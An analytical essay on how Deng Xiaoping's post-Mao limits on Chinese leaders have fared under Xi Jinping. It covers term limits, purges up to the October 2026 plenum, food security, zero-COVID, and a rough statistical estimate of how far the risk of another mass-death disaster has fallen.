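The best-known limit was in the constitution of the People's Republic of China (1982), but it covered only state posts.

| Post | Limit on terms |
| --- | --- |
| President and vice-president | Two consecutive terms |
| Premier, vice-premiers and state councillors | Two consecutive terms |
| Chairman and vice-chairmen of the legislature's standing committee | Two consecutive terms |
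| Chairman of the Central Military Commission | None |
| General secretary of the Party | None in the constitution; the Party's own charter of 1982 ruled out posts for life but set no number of terms |

The presidential term limit would not have constrained Mao, who was no longer head of state when he launched the Cultural Revolution. It began to matter in the 1990s, when people expected the president to give up his Party and military posts at about the same time. The legislature removed the limit in 2018. The following year, censors deleted a social media post entitled "Deng Xiaoping Abolishes the Lifelong Tenure System for Leaders", according to the China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press. The post came from a book issued by the Party newspaper's own publishing house.

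Retirement ages reached further because they applied to Party posts. According to *Balances, Norms and Institutions* (Fewsmith 2021), members of the Central Committee retire at 65, with a few exceptions, and nobody joins it after 63. In 1997 the leadership set a retirement age of 70 for the Politburo, and in 2002 lowered it to 68. The Party put the retirement ages for ministers and provincial leaders in writing in 1982, but the Politburo's age limit was an informal understanding among the leaders it affected.

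The 2002 retirement rule would have removed Mao too late to prevent the Great Leap Forward. He was 62 at the 1956 congress. If the Party had held its next congress on schedule in 1961, he would have been 67, still young enough for another term. He would have had to leave at a congress in 1966, when he was 72, and the Red Guards were already active by that autumn.

The Party held no congress between 1956 and 1969, although its charter called for one every five years. It has kept to a five-year schedule since 1977, even in the tense period after 1989. Regular congresses are themselves a limit on leaders, because a leader must put his team before a large body of officials on a fixed date, and his rivals know in advance when posts will open. Deng himself departed from the schedule in 1985 by calling an extra meeting that replaced a large part of the Central Committee.

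### Joint decisions and planned handovers

Deng wanted Party committees to settle major questions by majority vote, with the first secretary casting one vote like any other member. The general secretary, who replaced the Party chairman in 1982, was formally responsible for convening the Politburo and its Standing Committee but had no right to overrule them.

Majority voting alone would probably not have stopped Mao, since committees approved most of what he did, including the attacks on Peng and Liu. A vote restrains a leader only if people can oppose him without being ruined. After Mao, some protection for them developed by custom. Hua Guofeng lost the chairmanship in 1981 but stayed on the Central Committee for another two decades. There was also an understanding that nobody would prosecute a member of the Standing Committee, even in retirement. This shielded corrupt leaders along with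 honest ones, but it made losing an argument less dangerous.

Zhao Ziyang was less lucky. He opposed martial law in 1989 and spent most of his remaining years under house arrest.

The planned handover was meant to settle succession, which is especially dangerous in a dictatorship. Under Mao, the heir depended entirely on Mao's favour. Liu Shaoqi and Lin Biao were each his heir, and both were dead within five years of Mao turning on Liu. In *Answers to the Italian Journalist Oriana Fallaci* (Deng, 1980), two interviews given within a week of his speech, Deng called it "feudal" for a leader to choose his own successor.

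Deng's solution was to have someone other than the sitting leader choose the successor, and to do it early. In 1992 Hu Jintao joined the Standing Committee at 49, and Deng designated him to follow Jiang Zemin, who had been general secretary only since 1989. Fewsmith thinks Deng intended power to alternate between wings of the Party, so that neither would feel shut out. This arrangement gives the leader less reason to destroy his likely successor, since he can't pick a replacement, and it gives his opponents a reason to wait. It might well have prevented Mao's attack on Liu. But no law or Party rule required it, and it depended on someone with enough authority to impose a choice on the sitting leader.

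### Party and government

In 1958 Party secretaries took economic decisions away from the planners, and the commune made the same officials responsible for running the farms, governing the district and reporting the harvest. Deng proposed to divide the work again, so that ministries and local governments, instead of Party committees, would decide government business and issue their own orders. He also suggested trials in which managers would replace Party committees in running factories.

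The 1982 constitution carried out part of this in the countryside by creating township governments and leaving the communes as economic co-operatives. If that division had existed during the Leap, a township head could have counted the harvest without also being responsible for growing it, although he would still have wanted to please the same Party secretary. Separating Party from government was probably the weakest of the limits, because Deng said that government would continue to work under the Party's political leadership, and Party committees kept appointing the officials who were supposed to be separate from them.

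### Farms, markets and foreign trade

Household contracts, which set no rules for leaders, gave farmers the most effective protection against famine. Under these contracts, a family farmed its own plot of collective land, delivered an agreed amount to the state or the collective, and kept or sold the rest. Officials in Anhui had tried a similar system in 1961 until Mao stopped it, and in the late 1970s the province was again among the first to adopt one. By 1981 the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee was crediting record harvests to higher state prices, payment by output, larger private plots and the return of village markets.

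Economic practice changed before the law did. The 1982 constitution still listed the communes and gave the market only a "supplementary role" to the plan, but within two years nearly all villages had switched to household contracts. In 1985 the government announced that contracts would replace compulsory procurement, although many local officials kept treating the contracts as quotas. A 1993 amendment wrote household farming and the market economy into the constitution.

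These changes would have interrupted the famine in several ways. Families could store their own grain again, market prices revealed shortages and gave traders a reason to bring food to places that lacked it, and officials could no longer easily order farmers into steelmaking. The changes are also hard to undo, because restoring the old system would mean taking land and grain from nearly 200 million households.

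Foreign trade is a more doubtful safeguard. China traded throughout the famine, and its exports made the famine worse. The scale and purpose of trade changed after 1978. The constitution allowed foreign firms to invest, and the economy came to need foreign customers and technology, so a leader who wrecked relations with other countries would suffer for it at home. China could also earn enough to import grain in a bad year, which it had done belatedly in 1961.

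### Bad news and class enemies

The reformers wanted better information, within limits. On paper, the 1982 constitution guaranteed freedom of speech and of the press, allowed the legislature to set up committees of inquiry, and created a national audit office protected from interference. But the auditors worked under the premier, and no court could enforce freedom of the press against the Party.

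Official statistics improved. A 1983 law made it an offence to falsify them, and the National Bureau of Statistics set up its own rural survey teams, so it no longer relied wholly on local bureaus like those that had fabricated harvest figures in 1958. The Party also cleared most of the people it had branded as rightists in 1957, and some newspapers began to expose local abuses.

Criticising the leadership remained risky. In 1979 a court sentenced Wei Jingsheng, a Beijing electrician, to 15 years in prison after he warned in print that Deng might become a new dictator. In 1980 the legislature removed the constitutional right to put up wall posters. The leaders associated posters with the Red Guards, but posters had also been one of the few ways for ordinary people to complain in public. People could report a county's problems to higher levels more easily than before, but they still put themselves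 at risk if they reported problems with the top leaders' own policies.

Families like those killed in Binyang gained more from the end of class labels. From 1979 the Party reclassified most former landlords and rich peasants, along with their children, as ordinary working people. It dropped the slogan that made class struggle its central task and enacted the first criminal code since 1949. Without the labels, local officials no longer had a ready-made list of enemies. But the constitution still said that class struggle would continue "within certain limits", and the police could still arrest people as counter-revolutionaries.

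Deng also ruled out the mass campaign as a way of governing. He told the Politburo in 1980 that no system had ever been reformed by replacing patient work with a mass movement. This was only an attitude, but it was widely shared among officials whom crowds had paraded through the streets. When conservatives launched a campaign against "spiritual pollution" from the West in 1983, other leaders limited its scope and it faded within months.

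### Did the limits ever bind anyone?

For about a decade, many scholars thought China had solved the problem Deng described. Their main evidence was Hu Jintao's succession of Jiang Zemin as general secretary in 2002. The political scientist Andrew Nathan wrote in 2003 that no earlier succession in the People's Republic had been arranged so far in advance or transferred power so clearly. He attributed this to firmer norms, promotion on merit, specialised institutions and wider channels for participation. Cheng Li and Alice Miller also saw a collective leadership that followed settled procedures. The second orderly handover, to Xi Jinping in 2012, seemed to confirm this view. Milan Svolik, a scholar of dictatorships, expected Xi to serve no more than two terms.

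Fewsmith argues that these scholars mistook habits for institutions. He defines an institution as a widely accepted rule that is hard to change, and says it needs a third party able to enforce it on the powerful. China had no such enforcer, only a balance between groups whose strength shifted as people rose, fell or died. In the 1980s Deng stood between reformers and conservatives. Zhao Ziyang was premier but couldn't choose the head of the State Planning Commission, because the commission was the domain of Chen Yun, the veteran planner whom Mao had humiliated in 1958. Hu Yaobang was general secretary but didn't control the propaganda department.

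Deng's conduct is the best evidence for this view. He never headed the Party, yet he engineered the removal of Hu Yaobang in 1987 and of Zhao in 1989, when each seemed unwilling to suppress student protests. According to The China Story, he also decided to send the army into Beijing in June 1989. That September, in *We Are Confident That We Can Handle China's Affairs Well*, Deng (1989) said he was trying to get used to "complete retirement". In 1992, holding no office, he toured southern China calling for faster economic reform without consulting Jiang, and senior leaders who disagreed went along. Much of China's later prosperity followed from that intervention, but a system that lets a retired leader do this has no means of stopping one with worse aims.

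The 2002 handover also looks less orderly on closer inspection. Deng had chosen Hu Jintao, so the succession followed one man's decision rather than a procedure. Jiang kept the chairmanship of the Central Military Commission for another two years. The Standing Committee grew from seven members to nine, and Jiang's followers took several of the seats. Fewsmith concludes that Hu never gained control of the levers he needed. Jiang also benefited from the Politburo retirement age, which he introduced in 1997, just when it removed his rival Qiao Shi.

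These limits may have been real even though they were later broken. Jiang would probably have preferred his aide Zeng Qinghong as successor, but he gave way to Hu five years after Deng died. According to Fewsmith, Qiao Shi helped ensure this by telling senior officials, as he left office, that Deng had designated Hu and that the Standing Committee had approved. The story comes from an overseas news site hostile to the Party, so the details are uncertain. But the handover itself is not in doubt, and it means that a sitting leader kept an arrangement he probably disliked. Hu then gave up all three of his posts in 2012 and 2013.

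Another test is whether a leader's policy could be reversed, because the danger under Mao was that nobody could make him change course. In the summer of 1988 Deng pressed for the state to free most controlled prices quickly. When newspapers announced the plan in August, people in the cities withdrew their savings and bought anything they could store. The government shelved the plan within weeks, without a committee having to overrule Deng. The harm was visible at once in shops and banks, and his colleagues could retreat without anyone treating reports of it as treason. When the Great Leap Forward needed the same kind of correction in 1959, it took more than a year, and millions of people died as a result.

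Joint leadership did not protect people when the leaders agreed with one another. From 1980 they limited most urban couples, and many rural ones, to one child. In 1983 alone there were more than 20 million sterilisations, according to official figures, and many were forced. The policy did not cause deaths on the scale of the famine, but it shows that a collective leadership with term limits and retirement ages could still carry out a coercive campaign in almost every village in China.

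The political limits lasted as long as there were people with the standing to defend them. The revolutionary elders chose the successors, and after them Jiang and his network surrounded Hu and, at first, Xi. The China Story points out that by the time Xi took office, Deng and the other elders were dead and Jiang was in his late eighties. The protections against famine had always depended less on the elders than on farmers who owned their harvests and traders who could move grain.

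## Which of those limits still hold?

Xi Jinping has removed most of the limits on the leader or left them with no real force. The economic arrangements that protect people from famine are still in place, and the Party still holds its congresses on schedule.

| Limit | State at the end of 2026 | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two terms for the president | Gone | The legislature abolished it in March 2018 |
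| Retirement from the Politburo at 68 | Applies when Xi wants it to | Xi and two allies stayed past the age in 2022 |
| Early choice of a successor | Gone | Xi promoted no heir in 2017 or 2022 |
| No prosecution of the very top leaders | Gone | A court jailed Zhou Yongkang for life in 2015 |
| Joint decisions in the Standing Committee | Survives in form | Xi's allies have held every other seat since 2022 |
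| Separation of Party and government | Reversed | Major reorganisations in 2018 and 2023 |
| A congress every five years and a plenum every year | Holds | One plenum came months late, in 2024 |
| Household farming and food markets | Holds | Officials press farmers harder to grow grain |
| Foreign trade | Holds | China sells relatively less to the West |
| Official criticism of Mao's disasters | Holds on paper | New laws and censorship since 2013 discourage public discussion |

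### Terms, retirement and succession

The legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to end the limit on presidential terms. This gave Xi little in law, since no written rule had ever limited how long he could hold his two more important posts. *China in Xi's "New Era"* (Shirk, 2018) reports that Hu Jintao's advisers had hoped he would write a two-term limit for the general secretary into the Party charter, but he never did. *Burying Deng* (Czin, 2025), by a former CIA analyst, suggests that Xi abolished the presidential limit mainly to show that he could.

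The retirement age lasted a little longer. Xi can still use it to remove colleagues, but it no longer obliges him to leave. In 2017 he applied it to Wang Qishan, the 69-year-old ally who ran his campaign against corruption. In 2022 Xi stayed on at 69, kept Zhang Youxia, a 72-year-old general, and promoted the foreign minister, Wang Yi, who was also 69. The premier, Li Keqiang, and another member of the Standing Committee, Wang Yang, left the leadership at 67, although the custom would have allowed both another term.

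He has also stopped preparing a successor. Before taking over, Hu Jintao and Xi each spent at least five years on the Standing Committee and became a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. No civilian has been a vice-chairman since Xi gave up the post in 2012. Sun Zhengcai, a Politburo member whom many saw as a possible heir, was brought down by a corruption investigation shortly before the 2017 congress.

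Observers expect Xi to take a fourth term at the next congress, in the second half of 2027. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *China's purgemeister Xi Jinping strikes again*, calculate that this would keep him in office until 2032, when he will be 79. Mao died in office at 82. Tatlow and Feng also report that a Chinese businessman living in Tokyo has written an open letter asking Xi not to take a fourth term.

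A leader has reasons not to name an heir. Ajirotutu, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Terminal Authority*, point out that officials who now pretend to be loyal could gather around a successor as soon as there was one. But the longer Xi waits, the more his subordinates have to gain from manoeuvring against each other. Deng's arrangement, in which someone other than the sitting leader chose the next one well in advance, spared the Party some of this manoeuvring. Xi was the last leader to benefit from it.

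### The purges and the October 2026 plenum

The understanding that nobody would prosecute a member of the Standing Committee ended with the prosecution of Zhou Yongkang, the retired head of internal security. Czin argues that this understanding had kept an unhealthy peace, because so many leaders were corrupt that any of them could have ruined the others, and so nobody tried. Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao had waited until they were fairly secure before bringing down even one Politburo member. Xi began with the security services and the army, the institutions most able to threaten him. One early target was Xu Caihou, formerly the army's senior political officer. Xu had probably had a say in every general's promotion for years, so his disgrace gave Xi a hold over all of them.

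By late 2017 the Party's discipline commission had punished almost 1.4 million members. Gueorguiev (2018), in *Dictator's Shadow*, counted 35 full and alternate Central Committee members punished for corruption in Xi's first five years, compared with four in Hu's ten years.

At first, most of the senior officials purged under Xi owed their careers to earlier leaders, but by 2023 the purges had reached people he had promoted. The foreign minister, Qin Gang, and the defence minister, Li Shangfu, lost their posts that year, within months of taking them. Ajirotutu and colleagues counted at least 45 officials purged from the army and the defence industry between 2023 and July 2025. Since 2025 investigators have also pursued four members of the Politburo formed in 2022 (*China's Politburo shrinks as graft crackdown spreads*, 2026).

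- He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, disappeared from view in March 2025. The Party expelled him that October, and he became the first serving officer to lose that post since the Cultural Revolution.
- Zhang Youxia, the general for whom Xi had waived the retirement age, came under investigation in January 2026. The announcement of his expulsion in September accused him of disloyalty and forming factions as well as corruption.
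- Ma Xingrui, the former Party secretary of Xinjiang, lost his Party membership in July 2026, and prosecutors indicted him for bribery in November.
- Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai, came under investigation on 24 November 2026.

The Central Committee met between the third and fourth of these cases, from 26 to 29 October. Of the 376 members and alternates named in 2022, 279 attended. The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences* reports that the 25.8 per cent absence rate was the highest since Mao's time and that the 33 expulsions confirmed at the meeting were also a record. Purges explain many, but not all, of the absences. The Central Military Commission had lost five of its seven members, leaving Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who has spent his career enforcing discipline rather than commanding troops. The plenum promoted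 Zhang to the Politburo.

The Central Committee unanimously approved the Politburo's work. In Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), the leadership credited Xi with removing "serious dangers hidden within the Party, the state, and the military" and announced a new branch of official doctrine, Xi Jinping Thought on Party Building.

Chen's fall four weeks later surprised even close observers. Trivium China's *Turmoil at the Top* notes that his four immediate predecessors in Shanghai all joined the Standing Committee and that he seemed likely to follow them in 2027. He came under investigation five days after his last reported public appearance. Business executives had found him unusually candid, and Trivium China expects other officials to become warier of talking to companies. There is no evidence, however, that his candour caused his fall.

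Party officials defend the campaign as a service to the public. Zhang Fuhai of the discipline commission told reporters that the Party would rather offend thousands than let down 1.4 billion people, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says 'eliminated dangers' after 33 expelled* (2026). The corruption is real. Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute thinks Xi cares less about rivals than about building a disciplined system that will outlast him. But Xi had been purging the Party for ten years when he approved the 2022 leadership, so either his vetting failed badly or the standard for loyalty has risen since.

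The risk of another disaster depends less on Xi's motive for the purges than on what they have taught everyone else. In 1976 Hua Guofeng and Marshal Ye Jianying could arrest Mao's closest allies because they had standing of their own and the help of the commander of the leaders' bodyguard. Shirk quotes the military analyst Tai Ming Cheung's judgement that Xi controlled the army more fully than any previous Party leader, including Mao, who had to share power with the marshals of the revolution. That was in 2017, before Xi removed almost every senior commander he had appointed.

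Xi keeps dismissing officers he chose himself, so he evidently can't tell whom to trust. Ajirotutu and colleagues suggested in July 2025 that the loss of so many political officers had reduced his ability to direct the army as an institution. They still concluded that no rival had the standing to challenge him. They mentioned rumours that Zhang Youxia was the most likely challenger, and six months later he was under investigation.

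Even so, the 2026 plenum differed greatly from the one in October 1968, which expelled Liu Shaoqi with fewer than half of the surviving full members able to attend. In 2026, 162 full members attended, out of 205 seats. The absent members had been investigated, and those convicted usually go to prison, whereas Liu died in custody after public beatings. But both times, the Central Committee endorsed decisions that the leader had already made.

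### Who decides, and what they hear

The Politburo Standing Committee still has seven members and still meets. In 2017 it included two men associated with Jiang Zemin's network and two with Hu Jintao's. Since 2022 all six of Xi's colleagues have been allies or men who rose by serving him. Members of the wider Politburo must also send him a written report on their work every year. Joint decision-making can restrain a leader only if some members' careers don't depend on him.

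The Party began reversing Deng's separation of Party and government before Xi took power, and Shirk traces the reversal to 1989. Reformers had started to abolish the Party groups inside ministries in 1987, but after the Tiananmen protests the leadership blamed its near-collapse on having given up too much control and restored the groups. Xi went much further. By 2018 he held twelve leading posts. Gueorguiev found that seven had precedents under Hu and Jiang and five were new. Several were chairmanships of "leading groups", Party bodies that coordinate policy across ministries. The group on reform met about monthly and issued so many specific policies that Shirk called it a shadow State Council.

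In 2018 the leadership merged the government's supervision ministry into a new commission that works jointly with the Party's discipline inspectors and has the same rank as the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2023 the leadership set up new Party commissions for finance and science. In 2024 the legislature revised the law on the State Council to require the cabinet to follow the Party's leadership, and the premier stopped giving his annual press conference.

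These changes also affect what Xi hears. Before the congresses of 2007 and 2012 the leadership held secret advisory straw polls, in which senior officials could show which candidates they disliked. In 2017 Xi replaced the polls with private interviews and conducted 57 of them himself. Officials who could once object in secret now had to give their opinion of Xi's candidates to Xi or one of his colleagues. Gueorguiev predicted that disagreement would come to look like disloyalty, that people would stop volunteering it, and that policy mistakes would become more likely.

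Lower-level officials also face this kind of pressure. Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt, who teaches modern Chinese studies in Zurich, told The Straits Times that they now face punishment both for making mistakes and for doing nothing. They respond by documenting everything and "reporting the numbers the superiors want". County officials did much the same when they exaggerated harvests after the purge of 1957. Modern officials have more reason to fear being caught, because the statistics bureau has its own survey teams and people can complain online. They also have quieter ways to resist. Ajirotutu and colleagues describe officials "lying flat", or doing as little as possible while appearing to obey, which slows down good policies as well as bad ones.

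### Farms, markets and trade

Rural households still hold contracts on their land and sell most of what they grow. A 2018 legal amendment extends those contracts for another thirty years when they expire. China harvested about 706 million tonnes of grain in 2024, or roughly 500 kg per person, compared with about 300 kg in 1958. Compulsory procurement ended long ago. The state buys grain at a minimum price, and farmers can sell to private traders who offer more.

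Pressure on farmers has grown. Xi has made food security a priority, and a law that took effect in 2024 holds provincial leaders responsible for protecting farmland and grain output. In some places officials have ordered villagers to clear orchards and plant grain. This is wasteful and often unfair to farmers, who may earn less from wheat than from fruit. Unlike in 1959, however, households keep the crop or the money from it.

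Outside farming, the state cracked down on large technology companies from late 2020 and banned most for-profit tutoring in school subjects in 2021. Both decisions wiped out billions of dollars of private wealth within months, which shows how little protects a business when the leadership turns against it. But private firms still employ most urban workers. Moving a fifth of farm workers into steelmaking would mean breaking up a food trade that supplies hundreds of city markets every day, and the disruption would be obvious within a week.

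Trade restrains the leadership less than it used to. Indian Defense News' *Xi's Triumphs And Tribulations As Purges Deepen Across China's Leadership* (2026), a thinly sourced agency report, says that over half of China's trade is now with partners in the Belt and Road Initiative, Xi's programme of overseas infrastructure. Official customs figures put the share at about half in 2024. China's trade surplus passed a trillion dollars in 2025. The United States has charged an extra 12.5 per cent on most Chinese goods since July 2026, according to Trivium China, and was preparing further tariffs in November. Anger in Washington or Brussels matters less to Xi than it did to Jiang Zemin, but he still needs foreign buyers for China's exports.

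China also imports more than 100 million tonnes of soybeans a year, mainly to feed pigs and poultry. A war that closed the sea routes would quickly make meat scarce and expensive. It probably wouldn't cause a famine, because the country grows nearly all its own rice and wheat and holds large reserves. The pandemic is more worrying for anyone relying on trade as a limit, because China kept its borders almost closed to visitors from March 2020 to January 2023 and its exports still rose by about 30 per cent in 2021.

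### What people can say about the disasters

In November 2021 the Central Committee adopted its third resolution on the Party's history, after those of 1945 and 1981. Xi told the members that the basic conclusions of the earlier two still stood. The new text again blamed Mao for launching the Cultural Revolution and called it the most serious setback since 1949. It listed the Great Leap Forward among several mistakes in one sentence and did not mention the famine. More than half of the document covered the years since Xi took power.

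The official verdict has therefore changed little, but people have much less room to discuss it. In 2013 the leadership told officials to oppose seven subversive topics, listed by Shirk, including "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of its past that undermine its right to rule. That year Xi told officials that nobody should use the reform era to discredit the Mao era, or the reverse. In 2016 the authorities took over *Yanhuang Chunqiu*, a magazine in which retired officials had published frank articles about the famine and the purges.

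A 2018 law protects the reputation of "heroes and martyrs", and since March 2021 slandering them has been a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. A court jailed the journalist Luo Changping for seven months under this provision after he mocked Chinese soldiers who froze to death in the Korean War. In 2021 the internet regulator opened a hotline for reporting historical nihilism and said that platforms had deleted more than two million posts. None of these laws forbids accurate accounts of the famine, but editors can't know which ones will cause trouble, so the easiest course is to publish none.

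The last leaders who held high office under Mao are dead, and an official who was 20 when Mao died is now 70. Future officials will know about Xinyang or Binyang only if someone lets them read about what happened there. The memory of the Mao era has not disappeared, though. In March 2012, a year before he retired, Premier Wen Jiabao warned that without political reform a tragedy like the Cultural Revolution could happen again. On 13 October 2022, days before the congress that gave Xi his third term, police took away a man named Peng Lifa after he hung banners from a Beijing bridge calling for reform instead of Cultural Revolution and food instead of virus tests.

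### Zero-COVID as a test

The policy Peng protested against is the closest thing to a recent test of whether China's leaders can still correct themselves. From 2020 to 2022 the government tried to stop every COVID-19 outbreak through mass testing, compulsory quarantine and lockdowns.

The COVID-19 epidemic began with a failure of information. In early January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new illness, and the government did not publicly confirm until 20 January that it spread between people. After that the controls worked well. Before 2022 China reported about 5,000 deaths, and studies of death registrations found little excess mortality outside Wuhan. The United States had lost about 3.3 people per thousand to COVID-19 by the end of 2022. At that rate China would have lost more than four million people.

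The Omicron variant, which reached China in force in early 2022, spread too fast for the same methods to contain. Shanghai locked down about 25 million people for two months from late March, and many ran short of food. On 5 May the Standing Committee promised to fight anyone who distorted, doubted or rejected the policy. When the head of the World Health Organization called the policy unsustainable a few days later, censors removed his remarks from Chinese social media.

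That same month, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai and their colleagues estimated in *Nature Medicine* that if China lifted its controls at its vaccination level at the time, about 1.55 million people would die within six months. Their model also showed how to avoid this, mainly by vaccinating the elderly and supplying antiviral drugs. By late November, six months later, only about 40 per cent of people over 80 had received a booster, and the government had not approved the foreign mRNA vaccines for general use. Officials had spent the time on testing. Guangdong province alone spent 71 billion yuan on epidemic control in 2022.

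On 11 November the government relaxed some quarantine rules. On 24 November a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims. Crowds protested in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Some protesters held blank sheets of paper to represent what they could not say, and a few called for Xi to resign. On 7 December the government dropped most of the controls.

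The authorities first reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals between 8 December and 12 January. Hong Xiao and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023, estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January. They had no reliable national registrations, so they used obituaries of staff at three universities and scaled the result up to each province using the frequency of internet searches for funeral terms. The method is indirect, and the uncertainty range was wide, from 0.71 to 4.43 million. Zhanwei Du and colleagues used infection surveys and fatality rates to estimate 1.41 million COVID-19 deaths by February.

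Both central estimates are above a million, but the leadership's policy may not have caused that many deaths, because Omicron would have reached nearly everyone eventually. Singapore, which vaccinated most of its old people before letting the virus spread, lost roughly one person in 2,000. That rate would have meant about 700,000 deaths in China. By this rough comparison, the failure to prepare caused about 1.2 million deaths on the higher central estimate, 700,000 on the lower one, and none at the bottom of Xiao's range. The reopening may therefore have been a tail-risk event as defined here, and it is the only candidate in China since Mao's death. Over all three years, the policy probably still prevented more deaths than it caused.

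People who think the system corrected itself can point to the speed of the change. The leadership abandoned a policy closely identified with Xi within two weeks of the protests and did not purge the officials who had argued for relaxing it. The November announcement even came before the fire. In 1959 Mao answered criticism by restarting the campaign, and the government took another year to begin undoing it.

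The case for failure seems stronger to me. The leaders did not act on the model published in May, whose recommended measures would have prevented most of the deaths. They responded later to harm that millions of city dwellers could see and film, to empty local budgets, and to a virus that was already out of control. As in 1959, the Standing Committee had made it dangerous to doubt the policy when doubts were most useful. Then it ended the policy in winter with little warning, so hospitals and pharmacies ran out of basic medicines.

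There was no public reckoning afterwards either. In February 2023 the Standing Committee declared a decisive victory over Covid. Police detained some of the protesters, and Li Qiang, who had run Shanghai during its lockdown, became premier in March. Leaders who can't admit an error in public have trouble teaching their officials to avoid the next one. The feedback that did work depended on angry people with smartphones in rich cities, whereas the peasants of Xinyang, whom militia stopped from leaving their district, had no comparable way to be heard.

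### How far does Xi resemble Mao?

Shirk calls Xi's government a return to personalist rule and attributes it mainly to weak institutions. She compares the Central Committee to the cardinals who elect a pope. Both formally choose their leader, but a cardinal keeps his vote until he is 80, while a Central Committee member holds his job at the leader's pleasure. She also thinks Hu's collective leadership discredited itself, because each member of the Standing Committee ran his own domain unrestrained by the others, so corruption spread and reforms stalled. Many officials welcomed a stronger leader. In 2018, she worried most about bad decisions by a man surrounded by flatterers, and especially about a crisis over Taiwan or the South China Sea. Zero-COVID fits her warning about flattery and bad decisions fairly well.

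Czin agrees that Xi has destroyed Deng's system but thinks the comparison with Mao misleads. He argues that Xi has rebuilt the Party "for control rather than revolution or reformation", that politics at the top is less volatile than under Mao or even Deng, and that policies are less extreme. He wrote this in February 2025, and the Politburo has since lost four members, which makes the claim about volatility harder to defend. The claim about policy has held up better. Xi uses inspectors and prosecutors where Mao used crowds, and he has launched nothing like the communes. Deaths after the reopening were around three per thousand people even on the highest estimates, compared with more than forty per thousand in the famine if 30 million died.

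Gueorguiev disputes the idea that a stronger leader means a weaker Party. He draws on the political scientist Dan Slater, who studied how Mahathir Mohamad dominated Malaysia's ruling party without destroying it. Slater argued that a dictatorship's institutions exist chiefly to carry out commands and only secondarily to restrain the leader. Gueorguiev adds that Party leaders made room for a strong successor in 2012. They cut the Standing Committee from nine members to seven, five of whom would soon have to retire, and Hu handed over all three top posts at once.

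He also warned that the Party was running short of future leaders, which his own data can help test. He identified six younger members of the 2017 Central Committee who were rising fast, probably because of Xi. Business Today's *China's Communist Party expels 33 senior officials* lists two of them, the general Liu Zhenli and the former industry minister Jin Zhuanglong, among those expelled by October 2026. A third, Chen Jining, has also gone. Losing half of a group that looked like Xi's next generation in nine years is a real loss to the Party, even if it still obeys him.

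But even if Gueorguiev is right that the Party is as capable as ever, that wouldn't lower the risk of a disaster. Mao could requisition grain from half a million villages because the Party had officials in all of them, and in 1966 he had to break the organisation before he could attack its leaders. A leader who commands an intact Party can carry out a terrible policy more thoroughly than one who has wrecked it, so any reassurance has to come from what Xi wants.

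People often cite Xi's youth on that point. His father, Xi Zhongxun, a vice-premier, was purged in 1962 and spent much of the Cultural Revolution in detention. Red Guards also denounced the teenage Xi, and his half-sister died during the persecution. In 1969, at 15, he went to live in a poor village in Shaanxi for nearly seven years. Czin suggests that this helps explain why Xi avoids mass mobilisation. It probably does, and it makes him unlikely to tell students to attack their teachers.

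Deng had been through something similar, and so had many of the colleagues who helped him write the rules that Xi has now discarded. That experience can teach people that no one should hold so much power, or that being without it is fatal. Xi's conduct since 2012 suggests that he learned the second lesson and that he deeply dislikes disorder. That dislike protects China from another Red August, but soldiers, militia and officials did most of the killing in those years while restoring order.

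## How much risk do two past disasters imply today?

Mao's policies caused two disasters in 27 years, and China has had nothing as deadly in the 50 years since he died. These numbers are small, but they allow a rough estimate of how far the risk has fallen and how much could remain.

### Fifty quiet years

Two disasters in 27 years is about 0.074 a year, or one every 13 or 14 years. If disasters happen at a constant yearly rate r, and each is independent of the others, the chance of having none in t years is

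e^(−r × t)

where e is about 2.718. If Mao's rate had continued after 1976, r × t would be about 3.7 for the 50 years since, and the chance of no disaster would be about 2.5 per cent. So either China has been very lucky or the risk has fallen.

It is harder to say how far the risk has fallen. An annual risk of 6 per cent would still produce 50 years without such a disaster about one time in twenty. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, we can therefore rule out only rates above 6 per cent, which is not much lower than the 7.4 per cent under Mao.

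The 2.5 per cent figure also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it assumes we know the annual risk under Mao exactly. Perhaps it was only 2 per cent and China was unlucky. At that rate, two or more disasters in 27 years would happen about 10 per cent of the time, and 50 quiet years afterwards would not be surprising.

A fairer test is to assume that the risk has never changed. Each disaster would then have been equally likely to begin in any of the 77 years since 1949. The chance that a given disaster began in Mao's 27 years would be 27/77, or 35 per cent, and the chance that both did would be about 12 per cent. The risk very probably did fall, but our confidence in this should come mostly from knowing what changed, such as the end of compulsory procurement, and only a little from when the two disasters began.

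### Changing the count

The result depends on which events we count. The table's third column treats the Mao-era rate as if we knew it exactly, and the fourth uses the fairer test.

| Events counted | Mao's rate per year | Chance of so few disasters since 1976 at that rate | Chance of this timing if the risk never changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great Famine and Cultural Revolution | 7.4% | 2.5% | 12% |
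| The same, plus the killings of the early 1950s | 11.1% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Famine and Cultural Revolution as a single event | 3.7% | 16% | 35% |
| Great Famine, Cultural Revolution and the 2022 reopening | 7.4% | 12% | 28% |
| All four events | 11.1% | 2.5% | 13% |

There is a fairly good case for including the early 1950s. Official figures record about 710,000 executions in the campaign against "counter-revolutionaries" that began in 1950, and the killings of landlords during land reform probably bring the total above a million. Including these killings makes the drop in risk after Mao look clearer.

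Treating the two main disasters as one has the opposite effect. One reason to do so is that the formula assumes disasters are independent, but without the Great Leap Forward there might have been no Cultural Revolution. Mao attacked Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping partly because of how they had managed the recovery from the famine. The same row of the table applies if the Cultural Revolution killed fewer than a million people, as some estimates suggest.

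The deaths after zero-COVID are the most debatable item. Estimates of how many deaths the leadership caused by failing to prepare for the reopening range from none to more than a million. If we include these deaths, the evidence that the risk fell becomes weak.

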